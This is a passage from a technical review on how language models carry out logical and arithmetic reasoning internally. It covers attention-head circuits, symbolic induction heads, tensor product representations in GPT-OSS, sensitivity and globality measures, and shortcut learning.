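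The researchers studied the model just before it writes its first letter. By then it needs to have found the rule that ends in C, checked the facts about A and B, and chosen the fact that settles the question. When a model got an "or" problem wrong, it always chose the wrong first letter. Writing out the proof therefore doesn't help with the hardest choice, because the model makes that choice before it writes any steps. The tree model had the same difficulty with the first step of its path.

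To find the components involved, the researchers changed the question from C to E, for which the proof should start with D. They ran the model on both prompts, inserted one component's output from the second run into the first, and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B, a small number of attention heads had large effects. The feed-forward layers had very little effect, apart from the first, which seems to act mainly as an extension of the token embeddings.

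Pretrained models that add numbers compute the answer mainly in their feed-forward layers. The difference may come from the kind of answer each task requires. An attention head can copy the A that starts the proof from the prompt, but a model that adds 36 and 59 has to produce a number that isn't in the prompt.

The important heads in Gemma-2-9B form four groups, which act in order. Rule-locating heads act at the C in the question and find the rule that ends in C. The main one puts more than 85% of its attention on that rule's conclusion. Mover heads then carry this information to the last position of the prompt. At that position, fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts, and decision heads select the letter to write. Of the attention the main decision head places on the problem, about 80% is on that letter.

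As a check, the researchers ran the original prompt but fixed every head outside these groups at its activity from the prompt about E, so only the 13 heads in the groups could respond to the original prompt. On a scale where 1 is the model's usual preference for A over D and −1 is an equally strong preference for D, the model scored 0.94. The researchers then also fixed the groups, one at a time. The score fell to −0.97 with the rule-locating heads fixed, −1.11 with the decision heads, −0.40 with the mover heads and 0.17 with the fact-processing heads.

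The two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, so comparing them can't reveal any work the model does on the rules and facts before that point. To partly address this limitation, the researchers reversed the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and took only the attention keys for the rules from the reordered prompt. A head that locates C by its content should then attend to the wrong place and retrieve the wrong rule. The rule-locating heads were affected most, which is good evidence that they locate the rule by its content.

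The researchers call the models' reasoning "lazy" because the circuit mostly becomes active only after the question appears. They also trained small three-layer transformers on the same task. These were almost perfectly accurate but worked differently. A partial answer was already readable in the second layer, and the same components processed facts and produced the proof. The mechanism in a small network trained on one task may therefore be a poor guide to how a large pretrained model solves that task, even if the small network is more accurate.

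It is less clear that the two smaller pretrained models follow a rule for "or". The researchers tested them only on problems with "or", and a head that promotes the relevant letter marked "true" would get the example above right without representing the word. The evidence is better for Gemma-2-27B, which also has heads that attend to "and" and "or" in the rules. Swapping these heads' outputs between two prompts that differed only in that word strongly changed the model's preference. This model's circuit is also less sequential, because many of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of through the decision heads.

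*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention heads have similarly specialised roles in Qwen3, a family of open models, on problems that give truth values and then an expression to evaluate. Heads in the early layers attend to the commas that separate the facts from the expression. Heads in the middle layers gather the information in each clause at its last token, and heads from the middle layers onwards attend from the expression back to the words "True" and "False". If the middle heads gather each clause's information before the model reaches the expression, the model prepares its input more than it would under the "lazy" account. However, the researchers identified these types of head from attention patterns, which are weaker evidence than swaps.

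### Variables that stand for any word

In those problems, the prompt states the rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which the model has to work out the rule from examples. For example, the prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", then "stone glove stone", then "cloud fork". The next word should be "cloud", because the third word always repeats the first, which is called the ABA pattern. In the ABB pattern, the third word repeats the second. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so associations between words couldn't help. Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

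They propose that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads work at the third word of each example. These heads find the earlier word that matches it and copy that word's position in the example, but not the word itself. The model thus stores roughly the same information at the second "lamp" and the second "stone", namely that the word has role A.

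In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the earlier examples and predict that the next word will also have role A. An ordinary induction head would not help here, because it copies the word that followed an earlier "fork", and "fork" has not occurred before. In the later layers, retrieval heads attend to the word with role A in the current example, "cloud", and copy it.

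The test of the first two stages is clever. Yang and colleagues paired each prompt with one that has the other pattern but the same answer. For the example above, this would be "river lamp lamp", "glove stone stone" and "fork cloud", which also continues with "cloud". They then inserted a head's output from the second prompt into the run on the first. If the head carries only a particular word, the edit gives the model no reason to change its answer. If it carries the role B, the model should apply the ABB pattern to "cloud fork" and answer "fork", which is the right answer to neither prompt. They scored each head by

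$$s = (\ell^{*}_{\text{fork}} - \ell^{*}_{\text{cloud}}) - (\ell_{\text{fork}} - \ell_{\text{cloud}})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for a word in the ordinary run and $\ell^{*}$ its score in the edited run.

The edits had the predicted effect at the third words of the examples in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but with the last two words swapped, so that the right answers differed. The effects in this test appeared in later layers. A fairly small number of heads accounted for each stage, and the three sets of heads were largely separate.

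Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers and had to remove almost all the heads in the model for a similar effect. This control is lenient, because the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter for the task. The swaps are more convincing, although Yang and colleagues tested them on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

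Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two behaviours had a correlation of only 0.13. They overlap much more (0.82) with heads that other researchers had identified as the source of "function vectors", which summarise the task that a set of examples demonstrates.

This mechanism fits the definition of a symbolic rule unusually well for a pretrained model, because it applies the same operation to words according to their roles. The fit isn't perfect, though, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this remaining information about the words might explain content effects, in which a model's success at a reasoning problem depends on what the problem is about. A model that kept only the roles could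 not show such effects at this stage.

### Writing a structure as a vector

So far, the evidence on pretrained models comes from different models and methods for logic and for arithmetic. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the same method to both domains in one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. One of the researchers is Smolensky, who wrote *On the proper treatment of connectionism*.

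Their starting point is an old difficulty known as the binding problem. If a network represented an expression by adding up one vector for each item in it, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would have the same representation. The network has to record which number comes first. In 1987, Smolensky proposed a way to do this, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers (the items) in roles (their positions). McCoy and colleagues use the version

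$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a filler and $r_i$ the vector for its role. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers, and the sum adds up the tables for all the pairs. The matrix $W$ and the fixed vector $b$ turn this total into a vector $E$ of the length that the network uses.

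For a small example, let the vector for 4 be (1, 2) and the vector for 7 be (3, 1). Let the role "first number" be (1, 1) and the role "second number" be (1, −1). The expression 4 − 7 then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The expression 7 − 4 gives a different table, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). The first column, (4, 3), is the sum of the two fillers and is the same for both expressions, while the second column encodes their order. If $W$ joins the rows end to end and $b$ is zero, 4 − 7 becomes the vector (4, −2, 3, 1).

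A network can also recover the fillers. It can find the first number by multiplying each row by the role vector (1, 1), adding the products, and dividing by 2. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which makes (1, 2), the vector for 4. In a real network, $W$ may stretch and rotate the space so that no single entry has an obvious meaning, but the fillers usually remain recoverable.

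### Replacing the vectors in GPT-OSS

The method, called DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors have this form. The researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the fillers and roles that each vector encodes. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the equation reproduces the network's vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they run the network on new problems with the equation's vectors in place of its own and count how often it still gives the right answer.

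They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. An equation whose roles give each letter's position from both ends of the list worked almost perfectly in every kind of network they tested. An equation that gave all letters the same role, and so ignored order, worked badly on these tasks but much better when the networks sorted the letters alphabetically, which does not depend on the original order. This is direct evidence that a task can affect how a network represents its input, although including position still improved the approximation in most of the sorting networks.

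GPT-OSS received six tasks, including arithmetic and syllogisms. The arithmetic problems combined a multiplication and an addition of whole numbers from −9 to 9, such as 7 + −6 * 3, which equals −11. In the syllogisms, the model read two premises, for example "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and had to pick the first valid conclusion from a list of four, here "No gamblers are polite agents". The other four tasks were to predict the result of short computer programs and to rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

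The researchers fitted a separate equation for each of the model's 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors of every problem token in all layers, keeping the model's own vectors only for the instructions and solved examples, which are identical in every prompt. The prompt ended where the final answer begins, so GPT-OSS had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Unlike Maltoni and Ferrara's comparison of logic and arithmetic, this one therefore keeps the model, its training and the absence of written steps the same for both.

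McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes. The schemes differ in whether a token's vector encodes only that token or also the tokens before it, and in whether the roles depend on word order or on the structure of the task. In 7 + −6 * 3, the task-specific role of −6 might be "second number, negative, in an expression that has so far contained a plus sign". In a syllogism, a task-specific role might be "quantifier of the first premise". In the fullest scheme, each vector also encodes all earlier tokens, and each earlier token's role combines its position in the task with that of the current token.

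This fullest scheme gave the best results in all six tasks. With it, GPT-OSS lost at most 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy, in arithmetic. The schemes in which a vector encodes a single token did worse, so a token's vector seems to contain information about earlier tokens.

| | Arithmetic | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS's normal accuracy | Above 96% | 76% |
| Best role scheme | Task-specific, with earlier tokens | Task-specific, with earlier tokens |
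| Number of roles in that scheme | 185 | 1,772 |
| Number of roles in the matching word-order scheme | 94 | 1,956 |
| Accuracy with two unseen filler-role pairs | 43% | 94% |

The evidence for task-specific roles is more convincing for syllogisms than for arithmetic. A scheme with more roles has more parameters to adjust, which usually helps it fit more closely. In arithmetic, the task-specific scheme had about twice as many roles as the one based on word order, which could partly explain its closer fit. For syllogisms, the task-specific scheme fit more closely even though it had fewer roles than the word-order scheme.

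### Combinations that the equation has not seen

The last row of the table concerns a more serious weakness. An equation can fit a network's vectors well even if the network has no general way of combining fillers with roles. The network might instead store a separate, unrelated vector for every combination, such as "3 as the first number" and "3 as the second number". With enough dimensions, the equation can fit each of these vectors individually.

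McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks they had built, one using a tensor product representation and the other using a random vector for each combination. The equation fitted both networks almost perfectly on the combinations used to fit it, but on new combinations it succeeded only for the tensor product network. They therefore repeated the GPT-OSS experiments with some combinations withheld from the fitting.

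For arithmetic, they withheld the digits 1, 2 and 3 from the first position, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third. When a problem contained two unseen combinations, an equation that identified the two leftover items but not their positions would be right half of the time by chance. Accuracy reached 94% on the syllogisms but only 43% on arithmetic. These figures come from the problems the researchers used to tune the fitting. On separate test problems, arithmetic was again the only one of the six tasks on which accuracy was not clearly better than chance.

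This is the one clear difference between the two domains, and Maltoni and Ferrara would expect it, since the structure is more systematic in logic. But it has other possible explanations. Arithmetic has only ten digits, so withholding three from a position leaves seven from which to learn how that position changes a digit's vector. Small errors also matter more in arithmetic. Getting a number in an equation slightly wrong will usually spoil the answer, whereas a slightly distorted "gamblers" may still be close enough for the model to pick the right conclusion from a list of four. McCoy and colleagues warn that noise can cause this kind of failure, and they count only successes as evidence.

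### Editing one part of the structure

The interventions are better evidence for arithmetic. Because the equation is a sum, changing one item only requires subtracting its term and adding the new item's term. In the small example above, subtracting the table for 4 in the first position leaves exactly the table for 7 in the second, and adding the table for another number completes the edit. McCoy and colleagues made these edits to GPT-OSS's own vectors, using the terms from the fitted equation.

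For −2 + 3 * −4, which makes −14, McCoy and colleagues changed the 3 into an 8. The model should then answer −34, as if the prompt had contained an 8. Edits of this kind succeeded in 97.8% of cases, and swapping two numbers in an expression worked equally often. Over 31 types of edit in the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%. These results are much stronger than those of Levy and Geva, whose digit edits in Llama 3 8B seldom had exactly the intended effect. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because McCoy and colleagues changed every vector that should contain the item, in every layer.

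In a follow-up experiment, the researchers edited only the vector of the token concerned and left its traces in later tokens unchanged. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS thus seems to store an item's identity mainly at the item's own token, but to spread information about its place in the structure over other tokens.

The roles also reflect more than word order, at least in sentences. The researchers compared two edits that both moved an adjective from the fifth word of a sentence to the eighth, but between different grammatical positions. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, the two edits would be interchangeable. In the clearest case, each edit always worked on its own type of sentence and never on the other. But with some relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time.

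McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully realising them, which is close to what Smolensky argued in 1988. Besides the failed edits, they cite an experiment in which they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for its final full stop. The network reproduced 71% of sentences exactly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the equation's vectors, although it had trained only on the model's. The researchers take this to mean that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the equation supplies a clean one. However, the equation receives the correct words and positions directly, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost.

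### The same format with different contents

These results count against a strong version of the claim that strategy depends on the task, in which a model represents logic problems as structured symbols and sums only as quantities. GPT-OSS evidently represents each number's position and the operators around it, and uses this information to answer, so in this respect arithmetic looks much like logic.

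The results give much less information about the calculation itself. McCoy and colleagues state that they describe the structure of the model's vectors, and leave open how the model builds and later uses them. The equation also shows that the calculation must happen elsewhere, although the paper doesn't make this argument. Each replaced vector is a sum with one term for each token, and the term for one number doesn't depend on the value of any other. Suppose a fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries gave the product of two numbers. Its values for 2 × 3 and 5 × 4 would then have the same total as its values for 2 × 4 and 5 × 3, because the same terms occur in both pairs. But the totals differ, since 6 + 20 = 26 and 8 + 15 = 23.

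GPT-OSS nevertheless solved almost as many problems as usual with the replaced vectors. It must therefore have completed the multiplication at the tokens of its own output, where the researchers did not intervene. It could have applied a rule, recalled a multiplication table or combined waves, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these methods. Recall is quite plausible, since there are only 361 ordered pairs of integers from −9 to 9. The same limit applies to the syllogisms, because whether a conclusion follows depends on both premises together, and a sum of separate terms for each word does not express that relationship directly.

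The equation also places no restriction on the filler vectors. The small example used arbitrary vectors for 4 and 7, but one could instead use (4, 1) and (7, 1), so that numbers of similar size have similar vectors, and bind them to the same two roles. The result would be a valid tensor product representation, and a network could still estimate sums from it by fitting a function. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models could also serve as a filler. McCoy and colleagues used a separate filler for each digit, but they point out that the formalism also allows continuous fillers.

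A model could therefore keep its numbers in discrete positions and still treat each number as a quantity. This would fit Encoding-Regression-Decoding as Maltoni and Ferrara restated it, since their fitted function also receives each input bit with its position. Words such as "gamblers" and "painters" have no quantity to encode, and the syllogism depends only on whether two of them are the same. If the two domains differ inside GPT-OSS, the difference may lie in the fillers and in what the model does with them. Measuring the distances between the fitted vectors for the ten digits could help test this, because in a value space 4 should be closer to 5 than to 9.

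## Which features of a task favour which strategy

Maltoni and Ferrara's claim that strategy depends on the task is based on two sets of results. The table lists them with other results from small models, sorted by task and by whether the model wrote out steps before its answer.

| | Answer only | Written steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | Maltoni and Ferrara's binary models behaved more like a function fitted over values than like a bit-by-bit adder | Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 added column by column, but failed where a digit combination was missing from training |
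| **Logic** | Maltoni and Ferrara's models memorised the implications, or counted letters when flawed data allowed it | Maltoni and Ferrara's model looked up implications and chained them |

The original contrast compares arithmetic without steps to logic with steps, so either the task or the training could explain it.

The other two results suggest that much of the difference comes from the written steps, because these made the models rely more on rules in both domains.

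The task still seems to matter when there are no steps, because the binary models solved new problems and the implication models did not. But this comparison is also uneven, because the binary models trained on three quarters of all possible problems and the implication models on about one in three million (150,000 of roughly 469 billion). Arithmetic models can also fail on sparse data, as Bai and colleagues' directly trained multiplication model did. The labels "arithmetic" and "logic" therefore explain rather little by themselves, and it is more useful to ask which properties of a task matter.

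### Order and distance among the inputs

A fitted function is useful only if similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Numbers often meet this condition, and the binary models had more trouble with a gap in the range of values than with missing prompts that only looked alike. Lee and colleagues' small transformers learned sines and square roots, which Maltoni and Ferrara also mention, more easily than multiplication, and written steps made almost no difference. This is easier to explain if the models fit a smooth curve than if they learn a procedure.

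The letters in an implication task have no such structure. If a prompt states that A implies B, a model can't infer from this whether A implies C, and the alphabetical order of the letters is irrelevant.

Ordered inputs make approximation possible but don't guarantee that a network will use it, and networks can also use numerical methods on inputs with no natural order. For example, networks that compose permutations create their own continuous space by attaching numbers to positions, then check whether the numbers cancel. Several small models that add ordinary decimal numbers, by contrast, carry digits exactly, even though their inputs are ordered.

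### How many inputs can change the answer

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, propose a different measure of difficulty. To compute a function's average sensitivity, one takes an input of $n$ bits, flips each bit in turn, counts the flips that change the answer, and averages this count over all inputs:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

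Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. This version applies to functions with two possible outputs.

The standard example of a sensitive function is parity, which outputs whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd. Flipping any input bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity for $n$ bits is $n$.

Comparing two numbers is very different. Suppose the question is whether A is greater than B, and the numbers are 2 and 1, or 10 and 01 in binary. Flipping the first bit of either number changes the answer, while flipping the last bit of either does not, so the sensitivity here is 2. Over all pairs of two-bit numbers, it averages 1.5. For numbers with $k$ bits, the two leading bits contribute 1 on average, and the lower bits matter only when the leading bits are equal, which happens half the time. This gives

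$$s_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_{k-1} = 2 - 2^{1-k}$$

Deciding which of two seven-bit numbers is larger has an average sensitivity of 1.98, compared with 14 for the parity of the same bits. As the numbers get longer, the figure for parity grows without limit, but the figure for deciding which is larger stays below 2.

In the theory, sensitivity matters because an attention head takes a weighted average over the many positions of a long input, so a single bit usually shifts the result only slightly. When every bit must be able to change the answer, the network has to magnify these small shifts. It can use large weights or layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and strongly amplifies vectors whose entries are nearly equal. This amplification also makes the network fragile.

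Hahn and Rofin prove that if a network computes a function $f$ with answers coded as 1 and −1, then on long inputs a tiny random change to its weights causes an expected squared change in output of at least about $as_n(f)/n$. This ratio is 1 for parity and close to zero for the comparison. The weights of a network that computes parity are therefore an isolated point among the possible settings. Training is unlikely to find such a point, and small errors in the weights easily spoil the solution.

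Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small changes to the weights affected the output. The effect grew with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for three less sensitive functions. When a model instead wrote the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new value depended only on the previous one and the next bit, and the effect stayed small even at a length of about 300.

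The proof covers very long inputs, single outputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It doesn't describe how training proceeds or establish whether models that read only from left to right have the same limitation.

Sensitivity also predicts a task's difficulty better than it predicts the strategy a model will use. Two of the easy functions in the experiments, the first bit of the input and the average of all the bits, have low sensitivity, but a model can solve the first by copying from a fixed position and the second by numerical averaging.

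Addition shows the same ambiguity, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Two digits produce a carry when the first is greater than nine minus the second. For example, 6 + 9 carries because 6 is greater than 0, while 3 + 5 doesn't because 3 is not greater than 4. A carry is therefore a magnitude comparison, even when it has run through several columns. In binary, each output bit of a sum has an average sensitivity below 4. Flipping either bit in its own column always changes it, which contributes 2, and the carry contributes less than 2. By this measure, addition is easy whether a network tracks carries or estimates sizes.

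*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) applies the idea to star-shaped graphs, in which the whole path changes when the target does, and compares this to a function that isn't smooth. Dependence on a single token can't fully explain the difficulty, though, because the first-bit function also depends entirely on one token. The paper also cites Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), who extended the analysis beyond yes-or-no inputs and found that less sensitive functions were associated with greater robustness and less fragile solutions.

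### How many inputs give a first clue

Abbe and colleagues' globality degree concerns how learning starts. It is the number of input tokens a model must combine, in addition to knowing how often each token appears, to get a first useful clue about the answer. In the comparison of A and B, a model can be right about three times in four using only the leading bit of one number.

Globality degree and sensitivity give opposite predictions about how hard it is to learn the parity of a whole input. The number of 1s determines the parity, so the globality degree is zero, but the sensitivity is as high as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a high degree prevents learning, and that transformers can efficiently gain at least a small advantage over guessing whenever the degree stays constant as inputs grow. The second claim seems to conflict with the well-known difficulty of training transformers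 on parity. The two theories can both be true, because a network may learn parity at one length and still have a fragile solution that fails at others.

On parities over a chosen half of the bits they largely agree, since the overall count is then little help.

A chain of implications can hide the same function. Suppose that A implies C and B implies D, or else A implies D and B implies C. In the same way, C and D lead to E and F, either straight or crossed, and E and F lead to G and H. The question is whether A implies G. The answer is yes if the number of crossed levels is even:

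| First level | Second level | Third level | Path from A | Does A imply G? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | Straight | A, C, E, G | Yes |
| Crossed | Straight | Straight | A, D, F, H | No |
| Crossed | Crossed | Straight | A, D, E, G | Yes |
| Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | A, D, E, H | No |

If all the arrangements are equally likely, a model that has combined only two of the three levels can't predict the answer better than chance. Counting letters doesn't help, because each letter appears the same number of times in every prompt. The globality degree is therefore 3. Reversing any one of the three levels also changes the answer. As the chain gets longer, both the globality degree and the number of levels whose reversal changes the answer increase.

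Written steps remove this growth. After writing "A implies D", the model needs only the letter D and the arrangement of the next level to continue. Two tokens are enough at each step, however long the chain is.

Parity is a sum modulo 2, so it can be posed as arithmetic or as logic. In either form, the number of inputs the model must combine at once determines the difficulty. Abbe and colleagues proved that learning fails on a variant of the loop task with a similar structure, which has three labelled nodes at each level. They extended the proof to models that can write extra tokens but get no training signal about what to write. The training examples must therefore supply intermediate targets that are easier to predict than the answer.

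Research on reasoning without written steps suggests that training data also matters. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models generalised only after a long delay and with data that combined facts in many ways. Models also struggled to combine two facts that appeared in different paragraphs of the training text. These findings fit the idea that a model needs easier combinations to learn from, but the experiments didn't test the globality degree directly.

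### Serial steps and layers

A model that answers immediately can use only the operations that fit into its layers. A task that needs more layers than the model has therefore favours written steps. For example, the two-layer network learned tree paths only when it could write them upwards. But having enough layers doesn't ensure that a network will use them to reason step by step.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a 12-layer version of BERT, an older pretrained transformer. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The model has to decide whether a further statement about Alice follows, without writing a proof. They set one version's weights by hand so that the first layer sorts the text and each later layer applies the rules once. This version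 solved every puzzle that needed up to ten steps. The versions they trained on examples were given puzzles of at most six steps, but did not learn a procedure that worked on puzzles from a different generator. Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer network also had enough layers to chain five implications but did not learn to do so.

Arithmetic provides a counterexample. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a = 1 + 2, s = 3 − a, what is s?", with all numbers modulo 23. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. When the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them, it solved every new problem of up to five steps, the longest it had trained on. It solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

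Three experiments gave good evidence of intermediate results inside the network. In the first, a number in the first equation was changed and the resulting vectors were copied into the original run. This affected the answer along a diagonal, at later layers for later equations. In the second, the first two equations were changed in a way that left the second result the same, and the effect faded after that point. The third limited how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when tokens could attend only to the current equation, but recovered quickly once they could also attend to the previous one.

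The model does this arithmetic without written steps, but it still follows a sequence, using the positions of earlier equations as memory, rather than treating the whole problem as a single regression. The experiments don't show how it computes each sum. It might use angles, as other networks do for modular addition, or a memorised table, since there are only 23 possible values for each number.

The order of the equations probably accounts for much of this outcome. Each result was available before the next equation needed it, and the shorter problems trained the model on the opening steps of the longer ones. Maltoni and Ferrara shuffled their implications, so their model had to find the next implication before applying it.

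### How numbers are split into tokens

How numbers are split into tokens may explain some of the disagreement between studies of addition. Most of the evidence that models combine size estimates with last-digit cues comes from models that receive each number as a single token, while researchers have found most carry circuits in small models that receive each digit separately.

The format of the numbers also affects accuracy. Maltoni and Ferrara cite experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021), in which a pretrained model added and subtracted better when it read single characters instead of larger pieces of text. Marking each digit's place in the number also generally helped. The markers make it easier to line up digits from two numbers, as a column rule requires, but they would also help a model work out how much each digit is worth. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model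 used a column rule.

Abbe and colleagues changed the format of both the addition problems and the written steps. Each step could use only the question and the latest state of the calculation. With random spaces between the input digits, a model trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of 18 digits. With a less natural format that shifted the numbers at each step, a model trained on only 4 digits could add numbers of 26 digits. A repeated local rule would be expected to work far beyond the training lengths, as happened here, though the success still stopped at some length. The experiment can't show how much the number format and the restricted steps each contributed.

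How numbers are split into tokens changes how much a model must learn before it can apply a digit rule, but evidently doesn't determine whether it will. The binary models received every bit as its own token and still seemed to weight the bits by their value in the middle layers. Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B encodes each digit separately even when a single token holds the whole number.

### Shortcuts in the data

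When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in the training data, their model no longer calculated step by step. Its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, and was about as low when the test equations were in the right order.

The errors showed that the model had instead learned to collect the numbers with their signs, without computing the intermediate variables. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, this gives c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The method fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 then have to be subtracted. With the equations in order, the model solved 92% of five-step problems in which no variable was subtracted, 20% with one such subtraction and 4% with two.

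The shortcut was useful because, in the data the researchers generated, only a quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable. About 32% of five-step problems therefore had no subtracted variable.

These results also fit the theory of sensitivity, although Lin and colleagues don't make the connection. Each time a problem subtracts a variable, the signs of all the numbers behind that variable reverse. The final sign of the 6 therefore depends on whether the number of later reversals is even or odd, which is a parity. The model learned the part of the task that is a plain sum but failed on the parity. The model trained on ordered equations learned the signs without writing anything down, but its problems were short and it read from left to right, so Hahn and Rofin's proof doesn't apply to it.

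Four large models released in 2024 had similar trouble when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. The researchers infer that these models use the same shortcut, but did not examine the models' internal vectors. Newer models may behave differently.

Models can also take shortcuts on logic problems. Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles with two programs. One drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. The other first chose which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both could produce any puzzle of the permitted size, so a model that had learned the rules of inference should have done equally well on either set.

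| BERT trained on | Tested on | Two-step puzzles | Six-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rules | Random rules | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Random rules | Answers chosen first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Answers chosen first | Answers chosen first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers chosen first | Random rules | 53.0% | 69.2% |

A model trained on both sets reached 95.6% accuracy on new six-step puzzles from the same mixture. Accuracy fell to 55.2% after a slight change to the second program allowed statements to be proved in more ways.

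The researchers traced part of the problem to the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but can't invalidate an existing proof, so a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the random set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. After the researchers removed most of this imbalance, a newly trained model scored 68.1% on the six-step puzzles from the other program, compared with 57.3% before.

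Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This may be slightly too strong for the model trained on random rules, because its success on two-step puzzles carried over almost completely. That model could have learned a few real steps and relied on statistics for longer proofs. Their argument that statistical clues are hard to remove is more convincing. To balance the number of rules for most of the data, they had to generate about ten times as many puzzles as they kept. Balancing even one combination of three clues would have required at least 55 times as many.

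In Abbe and colleagues' first experiments with random graphs, a transformer soon exceeded 80% accuracy at telling whether one node led to another, but apparently did so partly by using a similar clue, the number of links each node had.

These shortcuts complicate the idea that logic favours symbolic rules, because a model that guesses from the number of rules, links or distinct letters is using a numerical estimate on a logic problem. Written steps make such estimates much less useful, as Maltoni and Ferrara's flawed implication data showed.

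## Tests that separate the two strategies

A model can solve a logic puzzle by counting the puzzle's rules, or get the last digit of a product from a digit pattern, so researchers cannot tell which strategy it used from the task or its score. They need tests on which symbolic rules and numerical approximation should lead to different behavior. The table lists the main tests, with predictions for addition where arithmetic and logic differ.

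| Test | What a rule mechanism predicts | What a numerical approximation predicts | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming symbols | Success once the model knows each new symbol's role | Failure until the new symbols have values | New tokens are hard to read and look up under either strategy |
| Longer inputs or unseen symbols | Exact answers at new lengths, apart from accumulated slips | Growing imprecision, worst in the low digits | The model may lose track of positions although its rule is intact |
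| Held-out regions | Success wherever training still covers every step | Most errors in the middle of a gap in values | A gap in values can also remove digit combinations |
| Size and pattern of errors | Errors of a whole carry or a misplaced digit | Small, scattered misses | An estimate near a digit boundary can flip a single digit |
| Probes | Readable items, roles and carries | Readable quantities | The network may not use what the probe reads |
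| Causal interventions | A changed carry alters only the digits that depend on it | A small shift in a value moves the answer to its neighbours | An edit can damage other information or miss the place that matters |

### Letters in place of digits

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with letters. In one of their ten mappings, 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt contained the complete addition table in the new letters, a description of the column method and two worked examples. The numbers had up to 20 digits.

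| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |

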